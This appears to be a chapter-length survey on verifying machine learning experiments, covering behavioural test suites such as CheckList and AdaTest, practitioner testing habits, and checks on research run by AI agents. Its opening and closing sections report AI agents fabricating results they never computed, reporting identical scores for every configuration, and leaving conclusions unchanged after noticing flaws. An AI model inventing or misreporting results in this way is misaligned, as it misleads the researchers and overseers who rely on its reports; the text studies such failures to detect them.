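AI agents have invented results when tested on reproducing published work. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers. Some worked from the ordinary material and others from a more structured record of the research. In two runs with the ordinary material, the agent could not complete the training and reported plausible values that it had never computed. In one run with the structured record, the agent reported the same accuracy for every configuration. A judge who did not know which material the agent had used detected all three cases.

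Agents may also give up too soon. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can run a prescribed method and reach the number its paper reports, notes that agents reproducing papers stop early. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test from early 2025 in which agents had to replicate machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27%, compared with 41% for people. Those agents are long out of date, and rerunning a baseline from its released code is an easier task.

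One safeguard is to withhold the published score and the tolerance from the agent until it has finalized its settings and submitted the baseline's outputs. A person or a separate program then compares the agent's score with the published one. The agent may still remember the published score from its training data or find it online, so the reviewer also needs a log of every run and has to confirm that the saved outputs produce the reported score.

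That confirmation depends on the files. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined 117 papers by three agents and found mismatches between the paper and its files in 5% of Codex's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's. A baseline score in a Kimi Code paper is therefore poor evidence of what the agent ran.

Often nobody can repeat the run. *Beyond the Text* (2026) assessed 188 repositories that research agents had produced and set aside 92 because they lacked the evidence needed for verification. Of these, 79 lacked the dataset or the trained model, ten lacked the code, and three lacked the report.

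## Behavioural tests for language models

Rerunning a baseline can confirm its score, but the score averages over many kinds of question, so it does not show whether the model handles negation, for example, or whether a misspelt word changes its answer. A behavioural test runs the model on inputs written to test one such ability. It does not require the model's code or training data. Scoring a slice of the existing test data can also measure one ability, but only if the dataset already contains suitable examples.

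### The CheckList grid

The best-known method is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester draws a grid with abilities as rows and three types of test as columns, then writes tests for as many cells as make sense. The suggested abilities include vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and robustness to typing errors.

| Type | What the tester supplies | When the model fails |
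|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | Simple inputs with known answers | It gives a different answer |
| Invariance test | An input and a change that should not matter | Its answer changes |
| Directional test | An input and a change that should move the output one way | The output moves the other way |

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so they partly avoid the test oracle problem. Both are forms of metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines as checking relations among the outputs of related inputs instead of comparing each output with a correct answer.

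In this example, which uses invented counts, a model labels text as positive, neutral or negative. For a minimum functionality test of negation, the tester writes the template "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}" and lists three negations ("didn't", "don't" and "can't say I"), four positive verbs and ten nouns. A program combines them into 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 sentences. The model should label all of them negative. If it gets every sentence with "can't say I" wrong and the rest right, it fails 40 of the 120, or 33%.

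For an invariance test, the program takes 500 tweets that mention a place and replaces the place name with another. CheckList counts a failure if the label changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1. If 35 tweets fail, the failure rate is 7%. For a directional test, the program adds "You are lame." to the same tweets, which should not make the result more positive. If the positive score rises by more than 0.1 for ten tweets, the failure rate is 2%.

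These rates depend on the tester's lists, so they do not estimate how often the model will be wrong in use. Adding a fourth negation that the model handles correctly would lower the 33% to 40/160, or 25%, without any change to the model. The rates are more useful for comparing two models on the same tests.

### Failures in commercial models

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table shows the failure rates on four of the tests.

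| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism, such as "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| A different place name (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| An added insult or complaint (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

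BERT and RoBERTa scored 92.7% and 94.8% on their usual benchmark of film reviews. They still scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the reviews that contained a negation, so even a separate score for those reviews would not have revealed BERT's weakness. Other words in a real review probably often give away the right answer. BERT may also have struggled partly because the tests were about air travel rather than films. All five models are now old, and the figures do not show how current models would perform.

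Ribeiro and colleagues also held a five-hour session with the team responsible for Microsoft's service, which already had its own tests for negation and other abilities. The team devised about 30 tests, and there was time to implement about 20. These 20 exposed many bugs the team had not known about, although the paper does not give a number.

A more controlled study split 18 people with experience in natural language processing into three groups of six. Each person had two hours to write minimum functionality tests for a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives the average per person.

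| Group | Tests | Cases per test | Abilities tested | Bugs worth investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of abilities. Templates produced about 40 times as many cases per test, but participants found only 0.7 more bugs with them, a difference too small to be reliable with six people per group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a new rater's scores gave nearly the same overall results.

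### Tests proposed by a language model

Templates still depend on what a person thinks to test. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present AdaTest, in which a language model proposes the tests:

1. The user starts with a few tests on one topic.
2. A program puts some of them, usually seven, into a prompt, and a language model writes many more.
3. The program runs the new tests on the model under test and lists the most likely failures first.
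4. The user accepts the valid tests, and the program draws on them for the next prompt.

The user's review is essential because the proposals are often invalid. One proposed test required a sentiment model not to label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative, although the sentence is a complaint.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with a tool in which they wrote every test themselves. They always used the manual tool first, so practice may account for part of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate this effect at no more than a factor of 2.5.

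AdaTest also found failures where CheckList had found almost none. Microsoft's service had failed 4% of CheckList's tests of clearly positive sentences and none of its tests of negated positive sentences. AdaTest users found that the service labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral and "I didn't think the food was that good" as positive.

### Training on the tests

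When a model fails a test, a developer may want to train it on similar examples. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) studied the effect of training BERT models on CheckList's published test suites. One model, which answers questions about a text, gave exactly the right answer to 84.6% of ordinary questions. After further training on the suite alone, its score fell to 3.8%, although it passed roughly 90% of new cases from the same tests.

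Mixing ordinary examples into the training data prevented this collapse, but the improvement did not always extend to other tests. The pass rates below are for models trained on such a mixture and are calculated from the combined scores that Luz de Araujo and Roth report.

| Tests | Sentiment | Questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| All tests, before training on the suite | 61% | 56% |
| New cases of tests used in training | 97% | 98% |
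| Tests left out of training | 91% | 54% |
| Tests of abilities left out of training | 71% | 52% |

The sentiment model improved even on abilities absent from its training, but the question-answering model learned to pass the tests it trained on and did not improve on anything else. An earlier study of hate speech detectors, *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), found that training on a suite lowered performance on abilities left out of training and on ordinary data. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence of an ability if the model trained on the same templates.

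A model can also pass every invariance test by always giving the same answer. One sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, although only 47% were. A test suite therefore also needs tests with known answers.

Ribeiro and Lundberg saw similar shortcuts when they used template sentences to repair a model that detects duplicate questions. The repair lowered the model's accuracy on a separate set of difficult sentence pairs from 44.4% to 32.9%. Data from several rounds of AdaTest raised it to 53.8%, because each new round exposed shortcuts that the previous repair had introduced.

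### Generated tests since 2025

Language models can now write whole test suites, but many of the tests are invalid. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA for negation and DROP for reasoning about quantities. Their first prompts produced few valid questions. After they revised the prompts several times and added automatic filters, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions were valid.

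All 16 quantity questions in a trial sample had been valid, but the true rate could still be as low as about 80%, so checking a generated suite requires a larger sample. The measured rate also depends on who judges validity. In a separate comparison, one of the researchers accepted 77.4% of the generated negation questions, while outside annotators accepted 64.5%. The annotators accepted an even smaller share, 58.1%, of the original questions written by people.

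Valid questions can still be too easy. Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions with agreed answers and tested five models on both the human-written and the generated versions. CondaQA groups its questions into bundles. Each bundle pairs one question with four slightly different versions of a passage, and a model has to answer correctly for all four.

| Model | Human-written bundles | Generated bundles |
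|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% |

Llama 3.3 came first on the human version and last on the generated one. The percentages are consistent with sets of only 43 and 44 bundles, which would give each score a standard error of about 7.5 points, so some of this reversal may be chance. But a researcher who used only the generated version could have concluded that Llama 3.3 was the worst of the tested models at handling negation, instead of the best.

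Tests made by changing existing text need no new reference answers, but they produce false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules about how a change to a text should affect a model's output. They used 36 of these rules to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual rules.

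In a manual check of 937 of these violations, at least about 40% were false alarms. If that share holds for the rest, no more than about 11% of the tests revealed a real fault. Some rules were much more reliable than others, so a tester can check a sample of violations from each rule and keep the most reliable rules. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the researchers' tool, which lets users add their own rules.

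Tests that language models write for program code have similar problems. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports that 35% to 51% of one model's tests were valid on one benchmark, and 54% to 73% of another model's on a second. According to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), suites written by language models caught at most about 30% of the faults in generated programs, even with a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults. These rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, but they are a reason to measure a generated suite's validity before relying on it.

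### Testing a claim about negation

Behavioural tests are most useful in research when a paper claims more than a higher average score. For example, if a paper claims that a new training method improves how a sentiment model handles negation, each part of that claim can have its own test.

| Part of the claim | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands a simple negation | "The flight was not good" | Negative |
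| It does not treat every "not" as criticism | "The flight was not bad" | Positive or neutral |
| The wording of the negation does not matter | "not good" becomes "far from good" | The same label |
| Adding a negation has the right effect | "I liked it" becomes "I didn't like it" | A less positive score |

The researcher should write the tests before seeing the new model's results, keep the test templates out of the training data, and report the failure rates of both the baseline and the new model. An average score cannot replace these figures. Negation occurs in 18% of the film reviews in BERT's benchmark, so a gain of five points on those reviews would raise the average by only 0.9 points, and a small loss on the other reviews could cancel it. The average could also rise by 0.9 points with no improvement on negation.

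Scoring by bundle is stricter because a model must get every version in the bundle right. On the original CondaQA questions, o3-mini answered 72.4% of questions correctly but got every version right in only 45.9% of bundles. People scored 91.9% on questions and 81.6% on bundles. A model that often gets one version right and a slightly altered one wrong may be relying on something other than the negation.

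### Unnatural sentences and disputed answers

Template sentences can be unlike anything a user would write. *AEON* (2022), which proposes an automatic quality check for such tests, notes that generated cases may contain bad grammar or words that do not exist. A failure on a sentence like that may not matter in practice. Making small changes to real text reduces the problem. However, a failure on a plain sentence such as "The food is not poor" is still evidence about a model's basic abilities, even if few users would phrase it that way.

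The expected answers can also be wrong. In CheckList's published suite, Luz de Araujo and Roth found pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" labelled as duplicates, so a model that correctly told them apart would fail the test. They also object to directional tests that treat a model's confidence as the strength of the sentiment, because low confidence may only mean that the sentence is ambiguous.

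Involving more people makes such mistakes less likely. To build *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate speech detectors, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose 29 abilities to test, based on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and had annotators check the test cases. The tests still reflect a view of what counts as hate speech, but readers can see that view and disagree with it.

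A pass shows only that these tests found no failure. The commercial services in CheckList's trial correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this did not prove the services fair, and AdaTest later found that Microsoft's service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. Even after 300 passes in a row, the failure rate on the kind of sentence tested could be as high as about 1%, and it could be higher on other kinds.

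In the invented experiment, the fault is in how the agent evaluates one of the two models, whereas a behavioural suite would test the models themselves. The suite could expose the fault only if its questions went through the same script with the same token limits, and if some of them needed answers long enough to reach the baseline's limit. Short template sentences rarely need such long answers. An invariance test of the script would be more direct. If a token limit is sufficient, doubling it should hardly change the number of empty answers, but doubling the baseline's limit would probably recover many of the 40 empty answers.

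## Which tests practitioners use

Most of what is known about how often teams run checks and act on the results comes from four studies. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) and *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) are based on interviews with practitioners. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) is based on a survey, and *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) is based on the test code of public projects.

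| Study | Sample | How the researchers chose it | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 18 engineers with models in production | Professional contacts and open calls on Discord, Slack and Twitter | Answers to open questions about developing, evaluating and monitoring models |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | 53 practitioners in India, the US, and East and West Africa | Contacts, mailing lists and developer communities | Answers to open questions about data quality in fields such as health and farming |
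| Serban and colleagues | 313 members of teams that use machine learning | Contacts who passed the survey on, and public advertisements | How fully the team follows each of 29 practices, from "not at all" to "completely" |
| Openja and colleagues | 1,588 test cases from 11 open-source projects | Filters applied to 29,972 GitHub repositories | What each test checks, and how |

### What each design can show

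Interviews are a good way to learn why engineers skip a check, but interviews with 18 people found through contacts can't show how common skipping is. If nine of them mention a check, some of the other nine may also use it without having mentioned it. Two later papers add little to this sample. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports on the same 18 interviews, and *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), on turning prototypes into products, is based on 13 practitioners, all in Europe.

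A survey shows how often practitioners use each test, but only among those who chose to answer. People who spend seven minutes on a questionnaire about good engineering probably care about it more than most, and they may also overstate how well their own team does it.

Test code in a repository shows that someone wrote a test, but not whether anyone still runs it or what they do when it fails. Openja and colleagues started from the 500 projects with the most stars and kept only those with a trained model, at least five test files and at least one release. Their 11 projects can show what kinds of test engineers write. They can't show how many projects have tests, because projects without tests were excluded.

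The table shows where the practices closest to the checks in earlier sections came in Serban and colleagues' ranking.

| Practice | Rank among 29 |
|---|---|
| Express the training objective as a clear metric | 1 |
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and scripts | 3 |
| Monitor deployed models continuously | 12 |
| Check for skew between models | 17 |
| Check that input data are complete, balanced and well distributed | 18 |
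| Have a colleague review training scripts | 20 |
| Run sanity checks on data from outside sources | 22 |
| Test all code that computes features | 23 |
| Run automated regression tests, which look for things that a change has broken | 27 |

A rank only compares a practice with the others, so the practice ranked 27th could still be fairly common. The 29 practices do not include repeating a run, comparing a model with a simpler one or running a behavioural suite.

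### Data validation

In the survey, about 10% of respondents said their team had completely adopted sanity checks on outside data, 34% said at least mostly, and 66% said at least partly. Whether these checks are common therefore depends on how fully a team must have adopted them to be counted.

Half of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described continuously monitoring the data entering or leaving their models, including checks on value limits, the share of missing values, and schemas. They found these basic checks useful, but the limits were hard to maintain because somebody had to set them by hand, and the people who knew the right values eventually left the company.

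Openja and colleagues also found many tests concerned with data quality, but these mostly examine code. A typical one checks that a function raises an error when given an array of the wrong shape. It does not check the project's real data. The repository results therefore neither confirm nor contradict what the survey respondents said.

Sambasivan and colleagues give the fullest account of why teams neglect data. They define a "data cascade" as a chain of harmful consequences that starts with a data problem and appears later in a project. Of the practitioners they studied, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more. In one case, collaborators changed the schema of a medical robotics dataset without understanding the context, and the team lost four months of data. In another, wildlife patrollers forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position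 every hour instead of every five minutes. A simple check on the interval between records would have revealed the error on the first day.

The practitioners knew that data quality mattered but had little reason to work on it. Publications and jobs went to people who built models, and clients wanted quick results. University courses used small, clean datasets, so graduates had never learned to collect or repair data. Teams also had no standard measure of data quality. They used the accuracy of the whole system, which often revealed a problem only after deployment.

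The 92% figure is the share of people who could recall a cascade in an interview about data problems. It doesn't measure how many projects have cascades or how many teams lack data checks.

### Drift monitoring

Monitoring of deployed models ranks 12th in the survey, well above most kinds of test, but the interviews suggest that many teams have alerts and pay little attention to them. Engineers often set alerts on every input and output column, and false alarms were the problem they discussed most. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and said that people typically ignored most alerts. Some of the alerts that could wait may still have reported real changes, so the 90% is not a false-alarm rate. Similarly, Google's figures on data alerts that later stopped do not show whether anybody acted on them.

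Engineers told Shankar and colleagues that computing the measurements was easy but that nobody knew where to set the thresholds. Labels could have shown which alerts mattered, but they often came late, and one engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for them. The same engineer doubted the value of a commercial monitoring service, which could help explain a past drop in performance but not prevent one.

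Seven engineers said that slow, natural drift caused them little trouble because they retrained their models often, in some cases every day. Nobody reported a scientific method for choosing how often to retrain. One team retrained every three to four hours because that was how long training took. Retraining does not help when the new data are corrupted, and the engineers considered sudden corruption a more frequent problem than natural drift.

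Monitoring is much less visible in repositories than training. Openja and colleagues calculated how each of 15 testing strategies was spread over the stages of development. On average, 20% of a strategy's tests concerned training and 6% concerned monitoring. Part of the difference is probably due to companies running their monitoring on internal systems that are not in public repositories.

### Unit tests of training code

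The sources broadly agree that testing is patchy. Tests of feature code and regression tests rank near the bottom in the survey. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) cites a count by Santos in which 65% of Python machine learning projects on GitHub used at least one testing library, though a single test was enough for a project to be counted. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the tests in deep learning repositories often covered only a few components.

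The engineers skipped tests and reviews mainly to save time. Most experimental ideas fail, so careful work on the code for each one can seem wasted. Several engineers also doubted that code review caught much, and one said it was "just really not worth the effort". But an engineer at a different company recalled a reviewer noticing that a large code change had reversed the labels (the correct answers) in the training data. The engineer could think of no other way the team would have found the bug, because it would have lowered accuracy only slightly. Four of the 18 engineers mentioned bugs with reversed labels.

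Where tests do exist, many allow for small numerical differences. About 17% of the test cases that Openja and colleagues examined accept a result close to the expected one. One common form accepts a result r for an expected value e if

|r − e| < 1.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

where d is the number of decimal places the programmer chooses. Suppose the invented agent had written such a test for its baseline, with the published score of 0.74 as the expected value. Its own score of 0.71 would pass with d = 1, where the limit is 0.15, and fail with d = 2, where the limit is 0.015. A reader who sees only that the project has a test for the baseline would not know which.

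Three studies examine tests written by coding agents, but they provide little evidence about training code. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) looked at projects that had received code changes from agents. Of 650 projects in TypeScript, a language used mainly for web software, 400 had a recognisable test framework. The study then selected the ten projects to which agents had added the most tests, so its sample can't show how often agents usually write tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests by agents and by people, and cautions that a person may have edited the agents' code before it was accepted. All three studies draw on the same collection, AIDev, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate samples.

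### Reruns and simple models

Evidence about repeated runs is mostly indirect. Keeping versions of data, settings and code ranks third in the survey, but this makes an exact rerun possible and does not show that anyone does one. Three engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study mentioned bugs caused by forgotten random seeds. One said that programmers start several processes to load data in parallel and forget to give each a different seed. To avoid such mistakes, some companies had engineers change only a configuration file, not the training code. Daily retraining is not a rerun, because the data change each time.

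Eleven of the 18 engineers said they preferred simple models or algorithms where possible, mostly because these are easier to maintain. Some teams also kept a simple model in case the main one failed. Preferring simple models is different from running the ML Test Score's check that a simpler model is not better. Production teams more often compare a new model with the one already in service than with a simpler one. Some engineers chose neural networks for simplicity. One team had to make predictions for hundreds of products and found it easier to train three neural classifiers than a separate model for each product.

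### Behavioural suites

Ten of the engineers described something close to a behavioural suite. When a live model failed, they added similar cases to the evaluation data so that the next version would have to handle them. At one company, three people met weekly to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. An engineer working on self-driving cars described separate tests for pedestrians, cyclists and roundabouts. Unlike CheckList's templates, these collections come from past failures, so they are realistic but miss problems nobody has encountered yet.

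Teams that build on language models seem to rely more on testing by hand. In *Testing the Untestable?* (2025), the most common method was manual exploration, in which people typed various inputs and read the answers. Fewer teams worked through prepared test cases, and automated tests of the language model together with the rest of the system were less common than tests of single components. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) lists 13 practitioners who used automated tests on a whole product, with methods such as public leaderboards and scores for word overlap with a reference text. Practitioners often described these tests as "bordering on useless", which suggests that teams may skip automated tests because the available ones measure the wrong thing. Eleven practitioners were turning improvised tools into reusable ones, but most teams had not finished this work.

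An evaluation suite also has to be the same for everyone who uses it. Seven of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues recalled bugs caused by coworkers evaluating models differently. At one company, each engineer working on a model had a private, slightly changed copy of the evaluation notebook. The company later introduced a single shared script with fixed settings. Such a script would have prevented the invented agent's similar mistake with its two token limits.

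### Common checks and effective checks

The most widely used checks may rank high only because they are easy to adopt, not because they are the best. Serban and colleagues note that the least adopted practices generally take more effort and knowledge. For example, writing down a metric takes almost no effort, while writing a good regression test for training code can take days.

The survey also asked respondents to rate their team's software quality. A statistical model predicted these ratings from how far the team had adopted six practices, including regression tests and code review, and explained about 90% of the variation among respondents left out of the fitting. This is limited evidence that the practices work, because the same person supplied both answers, and someone who thinks well of their team will tend to rate both highly. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived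 effects and had not established that these match real ones.

According to the survey, larger teams adopt more practices. They may also have fewer failures because they have more people to look for faults, so counting failures would not by itself show whether the practices prevent them. A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the practices from that of team size, for example by introducing a check in only some of a group of similar-sized teams.

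Low use is equally poor evidence that a check is useless. Few of the 36 Google teams tested for skew, although it had caused production problems for many of them. In the survey, logging each prediction with the model's version and input data contributed a lot to predicting whether a team could trace its results, yet it ranked only 19th in use. That result also depends on perceived effects, but a check can be rare because it takes a lot of time or money, or because nobody is responsible for it.

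### Research code

There is little evidence about how research code is tested. The most direct comparison is a 2020 survey by Serban and colleagues, which included many respondents from research labs. These labs had adopted fewer of the survey's 29 practices than technology companies had, but adoption was similar when the researchers excluded practices for deploying models. This suggests that research groups test their training code about as much as companies do. However, this is one result from volunteers, and it combines more than 20 practices, most of which are not tests.

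The other studies mostly leave out research code. Nine of the practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed worked at universities, but all of them were building systems for practical use. Openja and colleagues selected projects by popularity, partly to avoid experimental ones. Pham and colleagues counted repeated runs in published papers, not in the code behind them, so their count misses reruns that researchers never mentioned.

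Experimental code inside companies may be the nearest substitute. Shankar and colleagues report that changes to production code were generally reviewed but experimental code was not, and that even the most mature organisations had no coding guidelines specific to machine learning experiments. A faulty experiment at these companies still had to pass later stages of testing before it reached all users, whereas a published experiment often has no such later stage.

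## Whether production checks work on research by AI agents

A check that works in a daily pipeline should also work on a research agent's experiment if four premises hold:

1. A trusted reference exists.
2. The fault leaves a trace in what the check measures.
3. False alarms are few enough for someone to investigate them.
4. The agent does not write or tune the checks on its own work.

A daily pipeline supplies past batches for comparison and for setting alarm limits, and engineers write the checks before the data arrive. In a one-off experiment, somebody has to find data for these purposes and make sure the checks are written in advance.

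### What can replace yesterday's batch

| In production | In a one-off experiment | What a mismatch can reveal | When the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's data | The supplied dataset, before the agent processed it | Dropped, added or altered rows | The supplied data are already wrong |
| The normal range over past batches | Random subsets of a large dataset, or runs with other seeds | An unusual count or score | Every subset or run contains the fault |
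| The last model's score | The baseline's published score | A weak or broken baseline | Nobody has published a score under the same conditions |
| The last configuration | The other method's configuration | Unequal conditions | Both methods share the mistake |
| The list of scheduled jobs | The plan, fixed before the first run | Missing runs or a changed analysis | The plan itself is wrong |
| A past incident | Artificial data with a known answer | A script that misses a real effect or finds a false one | The real data behave differently |

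*An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) shows how a project can derive normal ranges from its own data. Its agent uses three programs to decide which crystal structures are sound. To help the agent tell a faulty program from unusual data, the researchers drew 500 random batches and counted things such as the files each program rejected. For each count, they treated the range that covered 98% of the batches as normal. Every batch with an inserted fault had at least one count outside its range. But each range excludes 2% of ordinary batches, so with ten independent counts, 18% of ordinary batches would also have at least one count outside its range.

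A new question has no reference answer to check against. The developers of PETSc, a library for scientific computing, compare the output of their example programs with stored files. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* that this comparison detects changes in existing programs but was not designed to judge new ones. Their benchmark for AI-written code therefore consists of problems with reference values.

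Even a comparison with a good reference can miss a fault if it is too coarse. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) asked a team of AI agents to reproduce published measurements of polarised X-rays from the black hole system Cyg X-1. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values within three standard errors, so a test that applied this tolerance to each number separately would have passed the result. However, all ten measures of the degree of polarisation were too low, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. Ten independent deviations would all fall on the same side by chance only 0.2% of the time. These ten were not independent, because they came from the same data, but a paper on a related pipeline traced the pattern to the weighting of the detected X-rays. The agents reported the offset as systematic but did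 not find this cause.

### Whether the fault leaves a trace

Researchers measure how many faults a check catches by planting errors and counting the alarms. Zhou's agents write their own analysis tools, and each new tool has to pass an automatic gate. The gate runs the tool's tests twice, searches the code for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, and checks that the recorded output contains the numbers the tool returns. A language model then reviews the code, and it comes from a different provider than the model that wrote the code.

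Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) is about a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers when its checks cast doubt on them. The study compares planted errors with the system's real ones, though the system is not a research agent.

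| Check | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou: automatic gate | 65 planted defects in tools | 28% |
| Zhou: gate and model review | The same 65 | 98% |
| Litvak: best AI reviewer | 100 planted errors in papers | 71% |
| Litvak: all reviewers pooled | The same 100 | 93% |
| Database study: four exact checks | 60 planted errors for each check | 100% |
| Database study: checks by a language model | 60 planted errors for each check | 70% to 90% |
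| Database study: all checks | The system's real wrong answers | 43.7% |

Zhou's gate missed 47 of the 65 defects. It tests mechanical properties, so a tool can pass if it returns the same number twice, records it properly and passes its own tests, even if the number is wrong. The model reviewer, which read the code and the instructions behind it, stopped 46 of those 47.

The exact checks in the database study caught every planted error because the researchers had planted the errors those checks look for. When the system made its own errors, it withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers, but it also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so its checks seem to have separated right from wrong only weakly. The researchers conclude that planted errors overstate detection in real use, and they recommend reporting both rates.

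The seven errors that none of Litvak's reviewers caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, but when an agent leaves out a planned run or a discarded result, the evidence is in the plan or the full log. A check has to start there and look for what is missing from the paper.

### How many false alarms a suite raises

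A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds acceptable for one check. If a suite has 20 such checks and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires on a sound experiment is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The suite therefore flags 64% of sound experiments. If 10 of 100 experiments are faulty, it flags about 58 of the 90 sound ones. Even if it also catches all ten faulty ones, only 15% of the flagged experiments have a fault. For the whole suite to flag only 5% of sound experiments, each check could flag only about 0.26% of them.

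This calculation is too pessimistic for checks that tend to fire together, because their false alarms fall on fewer experiments. It also doesn't apply to exact comparisons. A program that checks whether every planned run has a result file should almost never be wrong, so it adds few false alarms to a suite. It makes sense to limit only the number of checks that rely on statistical thresholds or a language model's judgement.

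A single check can also give many wrong alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that 10% of experiments are faulty, and that the check catches 78% of the faults, as torchtest2 did with injected bugs, and raises false alarms on 5% of sound experiments. The share of its alarms that are right is

(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.63

At 19% detection, roughly what torchtest2 achieved on real silent bugs, the share falls to 30%.

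The result depends heavily on how common faults are. The table keeps the detection rate at 78% and the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Experiments with a fault | Alarms that are right | Experiments that pass but have a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 2.5% of those that pass |
| 50% | 94% | 19% |
| 84% | 99% | 55% |

The last row uses the share of submissions that failed the integrity audit in *Into the Unknown* as its fault rate, though not all of those failures would overturn a conclusion. When faults are this common, false alarms hardly matter, but trusting a pass is risky because more than half of the experiments that pass are faulty.

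*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an over-sensitive check. The benchmark tests whether language models can build AI agents for business tasks, and the models must not see the hidden test cases. An automatic scan searched the files, model calls and event logs for text that might indicate a leak, and produced 348 hits over seven tasks. A person read the hits in context and found no real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which the models used for test cases they had invented.

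The researchers had deliberately made the scan over-sensitive. Reading the hits was feasible for seven tasks, since at two minutes each it would take about 12 hours. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments a week would produce far more hits than anyone could read. The 348 false alarms also do not show that the scan would catch a real leak. To test that, the researchers would have to plant one and see whether the scan finds it.

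Some measured false alarms are real errors. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) notes that if a reviewer finds a genuine error in a paper that the researchers had assumed to be sound, automatic scoring counts it as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate also varies with the type of fault, so a single rate for a whole suite hides these differences. When people examined automatic flags in agent-written papers for *YouRA* (2026), they confirmed flags for invented methods most often and flags for nonexistent citations least often.

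False alarms do less harm if an agent can resubmit its work, but resubmission also gives defects more chances to pass. Zhou's model reviewer rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, or 58%, which would be intolerable if each rejection were final. By default, though, the agents may submit a tool up to five times. If each verdict were independent, a correct tool would pass within five attempts 93% of the time, and an unrepaired defect would pass about 7% of the time, up from 1.5% with one attempt. Both figures are rough, because real verdicts on the same code are probably related. Resubmitting unchanged code does not help a defect pass an exact check, which returns the same answer every time.

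Alarms also work only if somebody acts on them. Production engineers ignore many alerts because few need immediate attention, and agents can be just as likely to ignore their own. Zhou cites a test with 800 agent runs in which the most common failure, found in 82.5% of the analyses, was that the agent noticed a flaw when it reviewed its work but reported the conclusion unchanged. An alarm that only warns the agent is therefore weaker than one that blocks the report.

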